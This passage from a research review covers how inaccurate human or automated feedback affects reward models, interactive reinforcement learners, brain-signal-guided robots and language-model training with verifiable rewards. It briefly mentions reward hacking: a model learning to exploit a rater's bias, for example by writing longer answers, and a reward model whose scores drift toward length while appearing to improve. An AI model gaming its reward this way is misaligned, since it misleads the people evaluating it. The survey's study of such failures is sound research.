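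One experiment seems to contradict the idea that errors on near-ties do little harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. The smaller of the two models changed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the near-ties were reversed, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

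But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Bradley–Terry raters are right on near-ties slightly more often than not, so a model can still learn by pooling many of their labels. In Wu's data, the near-ties were consistently labeled wrong, and pooling made the error worse. This result is a reason to worry about raters who share a mistaken tie-breaker, such as preferring the more confident of two equally good answers, but it does not show that random errors on close pairs do much harm.

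### How many preference labels are wrong

There is no answer key for preferences, so every estimate of how often preference labels are wrong depends on a substitute. Much of the evidence concerns HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs of chatbot answers. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites earlier estimates that 25% to 30% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong.

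Agreement between people gives one estimate of how accurate their labels are. Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 75% of the time. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, which under the same assumptions would make each side about 67% accurate. These calculations count every difference of taste as an error, so they probably overstate how many labels are mistakes.

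Raters also often miss a wrong label afterwards. In 200 trials, Wu asked participants to explain their choice but showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer in detail.

Another substitute is a program that looks for suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three datasets, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset labelled by people. If the flagged labels were exactly the wrong ones, SHP's labels would be only slightly more accurate than random guesses.

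A flagged label may still be correct, and the 39% is particularly hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of pairs, so the tool seems to have checked each answer separately. The rater only had to say which of two answers was better. If both were poor, the winner's "preferred" label would look like a mistake when that answer was checked alone, even though the rater had chosen correctly.

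A high error rate can also arise without carelessness. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model to score pairs of answers, treated its scores as the truth, and drew simulated votes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Of the 300,000 votes, 33.6% favoured the lower-scored answer. A dataset in which a third of the labels favour the worse answer may therefore consist largely of honest votes on close pairs, which would do much less damage than random slips at the same rate.

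### What happens when researchers flip the labels

Researchers can measure the effect of labeling errors directly by adding them. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF training pairs and trained two reward models on each version, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30%, its accuracy was still above 61%, and at 50%, where the labels contained no information, its accuracy fell to chance.

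These figures understate both the noise and the model's accuracy, because the original labels contain errors too. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, swapping 30% of all training labels at random would leave only 60% of them correct. A quarter of the test labels would also be wrong, so a model that agreed with 61% of them would be right about 72% of the time, by the formula for disagreement above.

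*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar decline in a model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced half the training labels with random ones, the model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. About half of the random labels would have been correct by chance, so this is comparable to flipping a quarter of all the labels. When every label was random, the score was 0.532, close to chance.

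A reward model's accuracy on test pairs can hide damage to the behaviour it selects. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped preferences reduced a language model's win rate against a rival by 30%. Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a model trained on the unflipped labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the choice improved on a random pick, and at 50% the improvement disappeared. The scores from the model trained on 50% flipped labels had become more closely tied to answer length, but its chosen answers still scored higher as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress.

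How many errors a model can tolerate depends partly on how clearly its internal representation separates the cases, so the same dataset can be adequate for one model and too noisy for another. Im and Li trained language models directly on comparisons, using three common methods and flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. In one task, the model had to recognise statements that express a particular attitude. Its representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy held up well until the error rate was high. In another task, where the representations were much closer together, accuracy soon began to fall almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels. In their theory, the data needed grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², and by a further factor when cases of the same kind are widely scattered.

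Aouad and colleagues tested most directly whether more comparisons make up for errors. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them so that each answer appeared in only one comparison. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and used the models to pick the best answers to 128 new prompts. Even when a third of the votes went to the lower-scoring answer, the chosen answers still improved as the number of comparisons grew.

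Each additional comparison helped less, however. Quality rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whether or not the comparisons contained errors. On that curve, going from about 500 comparisons to 8,000 improves the answers as much as going from 8,000 to 210,000. The noisy results followed the curve less closely, and Aouad and colleagues suspect it takes more comparisons for the errors to average out.

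## Right and wrong marks during learning: trading accuracy against frequency

A reward model usually learns from a finished set of labels. A robot or game-playing program can also get feedback while it learns, from someone who watches and marks its moves "right" or "wrong". It then has to choose its next move from only a few marks, before their errors average out, so the weight it gives those marks matters.

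*Policy Shaping*, which makes the strongest version of the claim, is about learning from right and wrong marks. Griffith and colleagues describe feedback by the probability L that a move gets a mark and the probability C that the mark is correct. They assume that the rater knows the best move and that errors arise between what the rater means and what the learner receives. Their method, Advise, treats each mark as evidence about which move is best, not as a reward.

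### Turning marks into probabilities

The earlier formula for the reliability of a majority also works for the marks on a single move. Write Δ for the lead, the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" marks. If the move was as likely to be good as bad before anyone marked it, then

P(move is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If each mark is 60% accurate, a move with eight "right" marks and five "wrong" ones has a lead of 3 and a 77% chance of being good. A lead of 10 raises that chance to 98%, and a lead of −3 lowers it to 23%.

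If exactly one move is best in each situation, a mark against one move also counts in favour of the others. The probability that a move is best is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ, where C is the accuracy of the marks and Δ is the move's lead. For example, if a game character can go in four directions with leads of 3, 0, −1 and −2, and the marks are 60% accurate, the first direction has a 62% probability of being best.

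The learner also uses the game's score to estimate the long-term reward of each move and how uncertain that estimate is, which gives it a second set of probabilities. Advise multiplies the two sets together and rescales the result. When a situation has few marks, or nearly balanced ones, the learner relies mostly on its own experience. The marks have more influence as they favor one move more strongly.

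Griffith and colleagues make their claim for any L above 0 and any C other than 0.5, given enough time. The claim holds only if errors are independent, the learner keeps collecting marks in every situation, and the learner knows whether C is above or below 0.5.

It can take a very long time for correct marks to reliably outnumber wrong ones. If each mark is right 55% of the time, a move needs about 540 marks for the majority to be right 99% of the time. If only one move in ten gets a mark, the learner would have to make that move about 5,400 times. By then it may well have learned the game from the score alone, a possibility that Griffith and colleagues acknowledge.

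### The Pac-Man and Frogger experiments

They tested Advise on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the player had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The rater was a program that looked up the best move in a list prepared by hand, so the researchers could set L and C exactly. Where several moves were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off all but one, so that each situation had a single best move.

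Each run lasted 300 games, and the learning curves average 500 runs. The researchers compared Advise with three methods that convert marks into rewards: Action Biasing, Control Sharing and Reward Shaping.

The paper's table of results seems to have the parameters for two columns swapped. The "Reduced Consistency" column lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and the "Reduced Frequency" column lists L = 1.0 and C = 0.55, but the text and the learning curves have them the other way round. The headings are probably right, because the text cites a result from the "Reduced Consistency" column as the most extreme failure under inconsistent feedback.

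The table below includes that correction. Each pair of scores lists Pac-Man first and Frogger second. A score is the gain in total reward over the same learner without marks, as a share of the maximum possible reward. The second column is L × (1 − H(C)), the most information the marks can contain per move.

| Feedback | Bits per move | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
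| Every move, 100% correct | 1 | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.07 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| Half of moves, 80% correct | 0.14 | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | −0.18, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.05 |
| One move in ten, 100% correct | 0.1 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.03 |
| Every move, 55% correct | 0.007 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −2.87, −0.32 | −0.47, 0.00 |

Advise gained almost nothing from constant feedback that was right 55% of the time, but correct feedback on one move in ten clearly helped. This counts against frequent, inaccurate feedback, but the comparison was uneven because the rare correct marks contained about 14 times as much information in total. A rater who marks every move would need to be right about 68% of the time to provide as much information, and Griffith and colleagues did not test that combination.

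Information per move predicts the order of Advise's scores in Frogger but not in Pac-Man, where rare correct marks did better than more frequent marks that were 80% accurate. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs (0.21 ± 0.05 against 0.13 ± 0.08), but it could be real. One mark from a rater known to be perfect is enough to show whether a move was right, which helps when training is short.

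### Why fixed rewards did so badly

When the marks were 55% accurate, Advise learned about as well as it would have without them. In Pac-Man, two of the other methods did clearly worse than learning without marks, and Control Sharing did far worse. These three methods don't estimate how accurate the marks are. Action Biasing gives each "right" mark a fixed positive value and each "wrong" mark the matching negative value, and adds these to the learner's own estimates when it picks a move. Control Sharing sometimes picks the move from the marks alone. In both, the influence of the marks grows each time one arrives and fades slowly otherwise, so frequent marks gain a lot of influence even if they are barely more accurate than chance.

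The researchers had chosen the values for these methods under perfect feedback, so they checked whether other values would do better. In Pac-Man, making each mark worth 1,000 points improved Action Biasing when half the moves were marked with 80% accuracy. When every move was marked with 55% accuracy, the same value pushed the learner far below the baseline, and the best value was zero, which means ignoring the rater. The best value thus depends on the accuracy of the marks, which Advise takes directly as a parameter.

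With Reward Shaping, the learner could also get stuck in a loop when feedback was rare or inconsistent, because the method adds the marks to the reward that the learner is trying to maximise. In Frogger this happened whenever a mark was worth more than one point. In Pac-Man the character moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

Task size matters too. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 situations, where half the moves got marks that were 80% accurate, Advise still beat the learner without marks. The other three methods had almost no effect, because the marks' influence faded too quickly for a game that took so much longer to learn.

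### When the learner misjudges the rater

Advise needs an estimate of the rater's accuracy, C, which is rarely known in practice. Griffith and colleagues therefore tested it with wrong estimates when the true accuracy was 80% and half the moves got marks. With an estimate of 55%, the learner did about as well as it would have without any feedback, because it gave the marks too little weight. At 80% accuracy, a move with three more right marks than wrong ones is 98% likely to be good, but a learner that assumes 55% puts the probability at only 65%.

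Learning was faster when C, the accuracy of the marks, was estimated at 100% than when it was estimated correctly. As long as the estimate is above one half, it changes how strongly the learner trusts the marks but not which move has the largest lead. When marks were frequent and fairly accurate, the leads mostly favored the right moves, so extra trust probably did little harm. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a worse policy, especially when marks are rare. A single wrong mark may then be the learner's only evidence.

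*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) tested the same formula with errors that were consistent rather than random. A simulated robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The marks were always correct in a randomly chosen share of situations and always wrong in the rest. Across ten settings of C, the learner did best when C, its trust in the feedback, matched the feedback's real quality.

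They also built a filter that estimates this quality for each move. After each round, it compares the marks with the total reward earned, and reverses or discards a "wrong" mark if the move was part of a very successful round. When the marks were correct in 40% of situations, learning with the filter beat all ten fixed settings. But the filter works only if the learner already has a correct reward to check the marks against, and rater feedback is most needed where nobody can write one down. In a small trial on a physical robot, with five runs per method, the filter made no significant difference.

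### How accurate and frequent real marks are

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurate people's advice was and how often they gave it. Twenty participants helped a program learn Mountain Car, a game in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At each step the program can accelerate the car left or right, or do nothing. Ten participants marked the program's moves right or wrong, and the other ten suggested moves.

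In the same group's *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants who marked moves did so on 27% of steps and were right 48.5% of the time. Those who suggested moves did so on 47% of steps and were right 94.9% of the time, although a random suggestion would be right a third of the time. If these figures are taken at face value, the marks contain about one bit of information in every 5,500 steps, while the suggestions contain more than half a bit per step.

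The marks may have been a little better than that. About two thirds of them were positive, so their accuracy depends heavily on how many of the moves were good. If fewer than about 45% were good, the participants still approved good moves slightly more often than bad ones. Bignold and colleagues suspect that many of the errors came from late key presses, which apply a mark meant for one move to the next. Advise would also misassign these marks, because it applies every mark to the latest move.

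A pause after each move avoids this. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) used such pauses when they asked 26 volunteers to mark moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. They then trained learners on the marks, using the formula from Advise and assuming an accuracy of 70%. On two boards, learners without marks averaged 426 and 354 points over 1,000 games. The averages rose to 444 and 372 with marks from a simulated rater, and to 462 and 413 with marks from the volunteers.

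The volunteers did better than the simulated rater because they approved various good strategies, while the simulated rater marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong. Scoring the volunteers against that one strategy would have counted many of their helpful marks as errors. Measured accuracy can therefore be too low when a task has several good solutions.

The volunteers left 30% of moves unmarked. Advise ignores unmarked moves, but Cederborg and colleagues found that learning improved if the learner took silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that silence would count as disapproval. Part of the gain came about because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so a learner could benefit just from preferring moves it had seen in the videos, whatever people meant by their silence.

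The instructions also affected the marks. Volunteers who were told that silence would count as approval produced worse data, with average scores of 447 and 371. Their marks were hardly more useful than the simulated rater's.

Using a single value of C also means assuming that a rater's accuracy stays the same. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 45 online workers 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. The workers gave the same mark both times for 76.3% of clips. If each worker had a settled opinion of every clip and made independent slips, about 86% of marks would have matched that opinion. This does not mean that 86% of the marks were correct, because a worker who made the same mistake twice would still count as consistent.

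Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. Repeated marks from that person would then add less information than the formula assumes. Some workers' standards also shifted. The pattern of marks changed significantly between the two rounds for 15 of the 45 workers, even though the task was simple and the session took about half an hour.

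Accuracy can also vary greatly between situations. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) studied suggested moves instead of right and wrong marks. In the simulation, a character had to cross a small grid. The advice was correct on every square except one, where it was a random choice among the wrong moves. A learner that relied on a model of this advice failed to learn the task.

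They estimated trust separately for each square, using how consistent the advice had been and how well things had gone after the learner followed it. This worked when the wrong advice varied. When the advice was the same wrong move each time, the learner did worse than one with no advice, because the consistency of the errors raised the trust estimate.

Scherf and colleagues then asked 28 people to help a real robot sort blue and orange objects into boxes with matching coloured labels, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense. People gave mostly good advice about reaching for and grasping objects, and their errors were mainly in the choice of box. Before they got any feedback on the results, they chose boxes slightly faster (a median of 1.6 seconds) than they gave other advice (1.8 seconds). In another task, where people knew that weight mattered, they took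 2.6 seconds to choose a box for unfamiliar objects and 1.2 seconds for familiar ones. Hesitation can therefore help identify guesses, but not mistakes that people are confident about.

### Why studies of frequency disagree

Some researchers report that more feedback is always better, others that a moderate amount is best, and others that frequent feedback does harm. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) state that frequent but inaccurate advice is worse than no advice.

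Their experiment does not test this. The learner had to balance a pole on a cart by moving left or right. With the worst of three simulated advisers it failed to learn, and did worse than a learner with no adviser. But that adviser spoke on only 24% of steps, the least of the three. It was right 47% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip when there are two possible moves. Nguyen and colleagues had taken both figures from the Mountain Car work, which had produced them by halving the numbers measured in people. With the three moves of Mountain Car, 47% is well above chance. (They blame the failure on an accuracy of 23.658%, but that is the adviser's frequency.)

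How the learner used the advice matters more than these numbers. It obeyed every suggestion at once, so each wrong suggestion became a wrong move. If a learner obeys an adviser who is right 55% of the time, more frequent advice makes more of its moves close to random. But a learner that counts the same adviser's suggestions as votes makes better decisions when it gets more of them.

Storing advice does not solve this unless the learner also pools it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the learner remembered each suggestion, but the simulated adviser never repeated one for the same situation, so each stored suggestion rested on a single judgment. To limit the damage from wrong suggestions, the learner followed stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often in later rounds.

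Even accurate feedback can slow learning when it is frequent. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach for targets. Whenever a movement took the hand further from the target, a simulated teacher could call it a mistake, and the arm would undo it and try another. The researchers varied the chance that the teacher would check a movement from 0 to 99% on five tasks, using two robots and two to seven moving joints.

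Experiments with robot arms reproduced most of the conflicting findings. On the simplest task, arms with frequent checks ended up with the lowest failure rates. On a four-joint task with the same robot, checking 99% of movements cut the failure rate by 50 percentage points early in training, but the best result was 3 points worse than without feedback. The seven-joint arm showed the opposite pattern. When the fastest group's failure rate had fallen to 25%, the failure rate with 99% checking was 61 points higher than without feedback. Arms with 99% checking later did slightly better than arms without feedback, though checking half of the movements gave the best final result.

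Harnack and colleagues attribute the harm to too little exploration. A teacher who stops nearly every mistake makes the task much easier during training, so the arm rarely gets into bad positions. In the test, it has to handle those positions without the teacher. Early in training, the best feedback frequencies made the task only slightly easier, reducing an untrained arm's failure rate to between 78% and 95% of its level without feedback.

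This harm arises because the teacher's corrections change which situations the learner experiences. It has little to do with errors in the feedback, and averaging would not remove it. The best frequency also changed during training, in different directions on different tasks. On one two-joint task, the researchers gave no feedback for the first 14 passes through the training data, then checked half of the movements, and after 18 passes checked nearly all of them. Over all of training, this schedule worked better than any fixed frequency they tested.

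## Feedback that guides exploration and feedback that defines success

In the experiments with robot arms, the teacher's corrections changed which positions an arm practised, but not what counted as reaching the target. Similarly, in many systems that learn from inaccurate feedback, people's judgments suggest what the learner should try, and a separate, reliable signal shows whether it has done the task. In other systems the judgments are the only definition of success, as when a language model learns from raters' choices between answers. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) observe in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward normally both determines which behaviour is best and directs the search for it. They argue that unreliable human feedback should only direct the search.

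### A maze with ten junctions

Suppose a robot has to get out of a maze. Every route passes through ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and only one of the 1,024 routes ends at the exit. A person points left or right at each junction. The robot follows the advice 80% of the time and turns the other way the rest of the time.

If the person is always right, the robot gets out after nine attempts on average. Suppose instead that the person misremembers two junctions and always points the wrong way there. The robot then has to disobey at exactly those two, which takes about 149 attempts on average, still about seven times faster than turning at random. When the robot gets out, a sensor at the exit registers it and the robot stores the route. This is the same route it would have found with perfect advice, so the two mistakes only slowed the search.

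Without the sensor, the robot can only learn to turn the way the person points, so it will earn full approval and never get out, however long it trains. Random errors would average out, but only with many judgments at every junction. If the advice is right 60% of the time and the robot follows the majority of five judgments, it gets all ten turns right only about 2% of the time. With 101 judgments per junction, it still makes at least one wrong turn nearly one time in five.

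Guidance can fail too. A robot that always obeyed would never find the exit if the advice was consistently wrong at even one junction. If the person was wrong about four junctions, the robot in the example would need about 2,400 attempts, more than twice as many as with no advice.

### Reading judgments from brain signals

Brain signals provide some of the least accurate feedback in robotics, so they are a good test of how much error guidance can tolerate. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp, which change when a person notices a mistake. This response is called the error-related potential. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG from twelve people as they watched a cursor or a robot arm that was supposed to reach a target. On average, the difference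 between their responses to wrong and right moves had a positive peak after about 300 milliseconds and a negative peak after about 500.

This pattern is easy to see when averaged over many moves. But a robot needs feedback on each move, and other brain activity partly hides the pattern in a single recording. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that software can still detect the pattern from one recording.

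The software first needs examples with known answers. For *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, each person watched a simulated robot make about 600 random moves, one every 1.5 seconds. A route-finding program worked out the best move each time, so the researchers knew which moves were wrong. They trained a small neural network on the 0.8 seconds of EEG after each move to distinguish responses to right and wrong moves. On new recordings, the network was correct 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the person.

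Some groups have done better. Iturrate and colleagues' software was right about 73% of the time. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) reported 91% with seven people, which is the average of the accuracy for right actions and the accuracy for wrong ones.

People could press buttons instead, but their accuracy falls as the pace rises. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, asked online workers to mark each move of a program in a maze. Even those who marked at least half the moves caught only 53% of wrong moves when the program moved every 1.5 seconds, and 22% when it moved every half second. In the group's own EEG recordings, software caught 73% of wrong moves and recognised 70% of right ones.

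The software detected 77% of the mistakes in which the program moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which the program stayed where it was, so the software's errors were not purely random.

### From a coarse policy to a good one

The robot in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* had to cross an 11-by-12-metre area without hitting obstacles. It could move forward or turn left or right, and the best routes took 17 to 19 moves. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other move. A robot that starts with random moves almost never reaches the goal, so this reward gives it very little to learn from.

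The researchers used human feedback to get past this stage. They trained a small network on about 1,000 marks of "right" or "wrong" to predict which moves a person would approve of, and the robot picked the move with the highest predicted approval. The network pooled the marks across similar positions, but the resulting policy was still poor. The robot then began ordinary reinforcement learning, and at first this policy controlled 80% of its attempts. That share fell steadily to zero by the middle of training, and from then on the robot learned from the reward alone.

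With simulated feedback that was right 60% or 70% of the time, the robot learned about as well as it did with a carefully designed reward for getting closer to the goal. It did not learn as well with feedback that was 55% accurate, which carries about a quarter as much information per mark as feedback at 60%. Without guidance, the robot failed to learn the task.

Seven people then gave live feedback through EEG for 25 minutes each. The software decoded five people's signals with 60% to 67% accuracy, and their feedback helped the robot learn. It decoded the other two people's signals with 56% and 57% accuracy, and their feedback did not help. By the formula for information per judgment, 1,000 judgments contain at most 29 to 85 bits for the first five people and 10 to 14 bits for the other two. Even 85 bits are far too few to specify the best move in every position, but the coarse policy only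 had to bring the robot to the goal often enough for it to learn from the reward.

These results do not establish a threshold between 57% and 60%. The software test session lasted five minutes, enough for about 200 moves. If the reported accuracies come from that session, each has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The same laboratory tried a harder task in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, where a simulated robot arm had to move a block around an obstacle. The learner asked for feedback only when it was unsure about a move. It also kept a separate store of marks that agreed with its own confident predictions. When the simulated feedback was 60% accurate, about 80% of the marks in this store were right. (Such a filter would probably keep errors that recur in the same situation, because the learner would come to predict them.)

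Asking about every move instead, with the same total number of marks, made the coarse policy 55% worse. The arm started again after each collision and had to repeat moves it already knew. Frequent feedback used up marks on those moves, and wrong marks could undo what the arm had learned.

Six people tested this system live, and four of them helped the arm learn. One of those four gave feedback so noisy that the coarse policy performed badly, but the arm still reached the best possible performance. For the other two people, the software was right only about 51% of the time, and their feedback was useless.

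The researchers also tried a hand-written reward for moving closer to the goal. The arm failed to get past the obstacle in every run, because going around it meant temporarily moving away from the goal. This reward had no random errors, but it trained the arm to pursue the wrong thing, whereas the noisy marks only influenced where the arm went.

### Adding brain signals to the reward

Other researchers add the decoded signal to the task's own reward, so the learner is rewarded for earning approval as well as for finishing the task. How much this distorts the goal depends on the signal's weight and on whether that weight shrinks during training.

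Xu and Agarwal's group gradually reduced the influence of human feedback during training. People watched 10 or 20 sample games before training began, and the researchers turned the viewers' decoded responses into an additional reward. The weight of this reward started at 3, fell to about 1.1 after 80 games, and was close to zero after 400. The program learned up to 2.25 times as fast as it did without feedback. With 20 sample games, this method took about 506 marks per person, compared with 2,070 when people judged every move during training, and the program still learned faster. Keeping the weight constant made training less stable.

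Two studies from 2025 used constant weights to train a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), the arm trained with human feedback succeeded 39% of the time late in training. It succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed hand-written reward and never with the task's reward alone. The software that decoded the feedback was 70% to 90% accurate for most of the twelve people, but the arm also improved when the decoding was less accurate.

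*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* compared five weights for the brain signals. The success rate was 22% without the signals, rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3, and fell to 14% at 0.5. At the highest weight the arm had the fewest collisions, apparently because it had become too cautious to finish the task. Results varied greatly between runs, so the exact ranking of the weights is uncertain. The best of three weights in the earlier study was 0.7, but the two scales are not comparable because the earlier study gave each move a bonus between 0 and 1, while the later one gave it a score between −0.5 and 0.5.

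None of the twelve people saw the simulated arm. Both studies replayed recordings from a public dataset, made while people watched a different robot. The later paper describes feeding these recordings to the software one after another, but not how the researchers matched them to the arm's moves, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from human judgments of those moves. The live experiments with the coarse policies are better evidence about people with weak signals. In those experiments, feedback from four of the thirteen people did not help.

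Brain signals can also influence learning without becoming part of the reward. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) measured brain activity with near-infrared light. Learning improved when they used the signal to adjust which past attempts the robot prioritized, and also when they used it to adjust the robot's targets for estimating the value of each move.

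### Choosing where to explore

HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), a method developed by Torne and colleagues, keeps human judgments out of the reward. People see two situations that the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal. A model learns from these comparisons to estimate the distance to the goal, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot then returns to a place it has already reached, usually one that the model rates as close to the goal, and tries random moves from there.

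The robot learns how to reach places from its own records. If it sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the bathroom, the record is still a correct example of how to reach the bathroom. A wrong comparison can send the robot to the wrong room, but the record of that trip is still accurate.

To test the effect of mislabelling, the researchers added random errors to the distances that a simulated rater used in a building with four rooms. With more errors, the robot took more steps to learn to reach the goal, but its final success was no lower. At one high noise level, the estimated distances pointed to three places, only one of which was the goal. The robot explored around all three and learned to reach each one. If the noise at this level had a standard deviation of 1 for each distance, the rater would have ranked two points about a room apart correctly only 64% of the time.

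These errors were random, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how HuGE handles raters who consistently prefer a dead end. HuGE has some protection against such raters because it occasionally picks places that the model rates as far from the goal, but the search would take longer, as in the maze example.

Torne and colleagues also compared HuGE with a method that uses human comparisons to define the reward. HuGE ended closer to the goal on all six simulated tasks. In this test, a program made the comparisons in place of people, with no errors added, so mislabelling cannot explain the difference. Even with the program's exact distance formula as the reward, ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly on the four tasks that involved handling objects. It tended to get stuck where every small change looked worse, a problem that HuGE avoids by exploring from many places.

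In 13 countries, 109 non-experts, most of whom spent about two minutes, made 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen robot. The robot learned faster from their judgments than from the program's. The researchers also varied how often the robot asked for simulated feedback in the four-room building. More frequent requests reduced the steps it needed but increased the total number of labels. Five comparisons per request worked about as well as 100, but one worked much worse.

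### Tasks without an independent check

The guided robots could recover from bad advice because the simulator registered when they reached the goal, or because they had accurate records of where they had been. Tests can provide a similar check when a language model writes code. Summaries and personal advice usually have no such check, so the reward model's scores define success. The success of 60% accurate feedback in robot navigation is therefore no evidence that equally accurate preference labels would be enough for summaries or advice.

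Iturrate and colleagues tested noisy feedback as the only reward. Their devices had no information about the target's location and learned only from live brain signals. After 100 moves, a cursor on a line of nine squares took routes about 1.2 times as long as the shortest one. A simulated arm and a real arm, which moved in two dimensions, took routes about twice as long as necessary. All three reached about 12 targets per run, compared with about two for random movement. Longer training might have shortened the routes further, but only if the errors were random.

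Torne and colleagues also had a real robot learn to draw the letter U, a task for which they had no reward formula. The robot started from five imperfect demonstrations and received 150 comparisons over six hours. To find out whether it had learned the task, the researchers asked two people to score the results from 0 to 10.

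## Random errors in the reward: slower learning, and the point where it reverses

When feedback is the only measure of success, the learner has no other way to tell that it has gone wrong. Since 2025, several groups have tested how much random error in this kind of reward language models can tolerate, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found small drops in performance, while Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found large ones.

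Almost none of these experiments involve human raters. A program checks the model's answers to math problems or runs its code against tests, and the researchers introduce errors into the program's verdicts. They use these tasks because they know the correct verdicts, so they can set the error rate exactly and grade the trained model correctly.

Reversing verdicts at random simulates a careless rater reasonably well. Someone who skims an answer or hits the wrong key makes mistakes that have little to do with the answer's content, so the model can't learn to cause them. Random reversals don't simulate a biased rater well, because a model can learn to trigger a bias, for example by writing longer answers for a rater who overrates them. The model in these experiments also learns directly from each verdict, whereas training on human feedback usually uses a reward model that has been trained on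 many labels.

### Youden's index

The first premise of the argument was that judgments are better than chance. Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, measures by how much:

J = share of good answers approved − share of bad answers approved

J equals 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. A perfect rater has a J of 1. A rater who approves everything has a J of 0, however many answers are good. A negative J means the rater is more likely to approve a bad answer than a good one.

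If both kinds of error are equally common, a rater with accuracy p approves a share p of the good answers and 1 − p of the bad ones, so J = 2p − 1. An accuracy of 60% gives a J of 0.2, and 55% gives 0.1. J also equals the average lead each vote adds to a majority.

### Why the update is proportional to J

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models on right-or-wrong rewards. It repeats four steps:

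1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

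Suppose a share s of the model's answers to a question is correct, and the checker approves correct answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b, so that J = a − b. The average reward is then sa + (1 − s)b. Subtracting it from the average reward for each kind of answer gives:

Correct answers: a − sa − (1 − s)b = (1 − s) × J

Wrong answers: b − sa − (1 − s)b = −s × J

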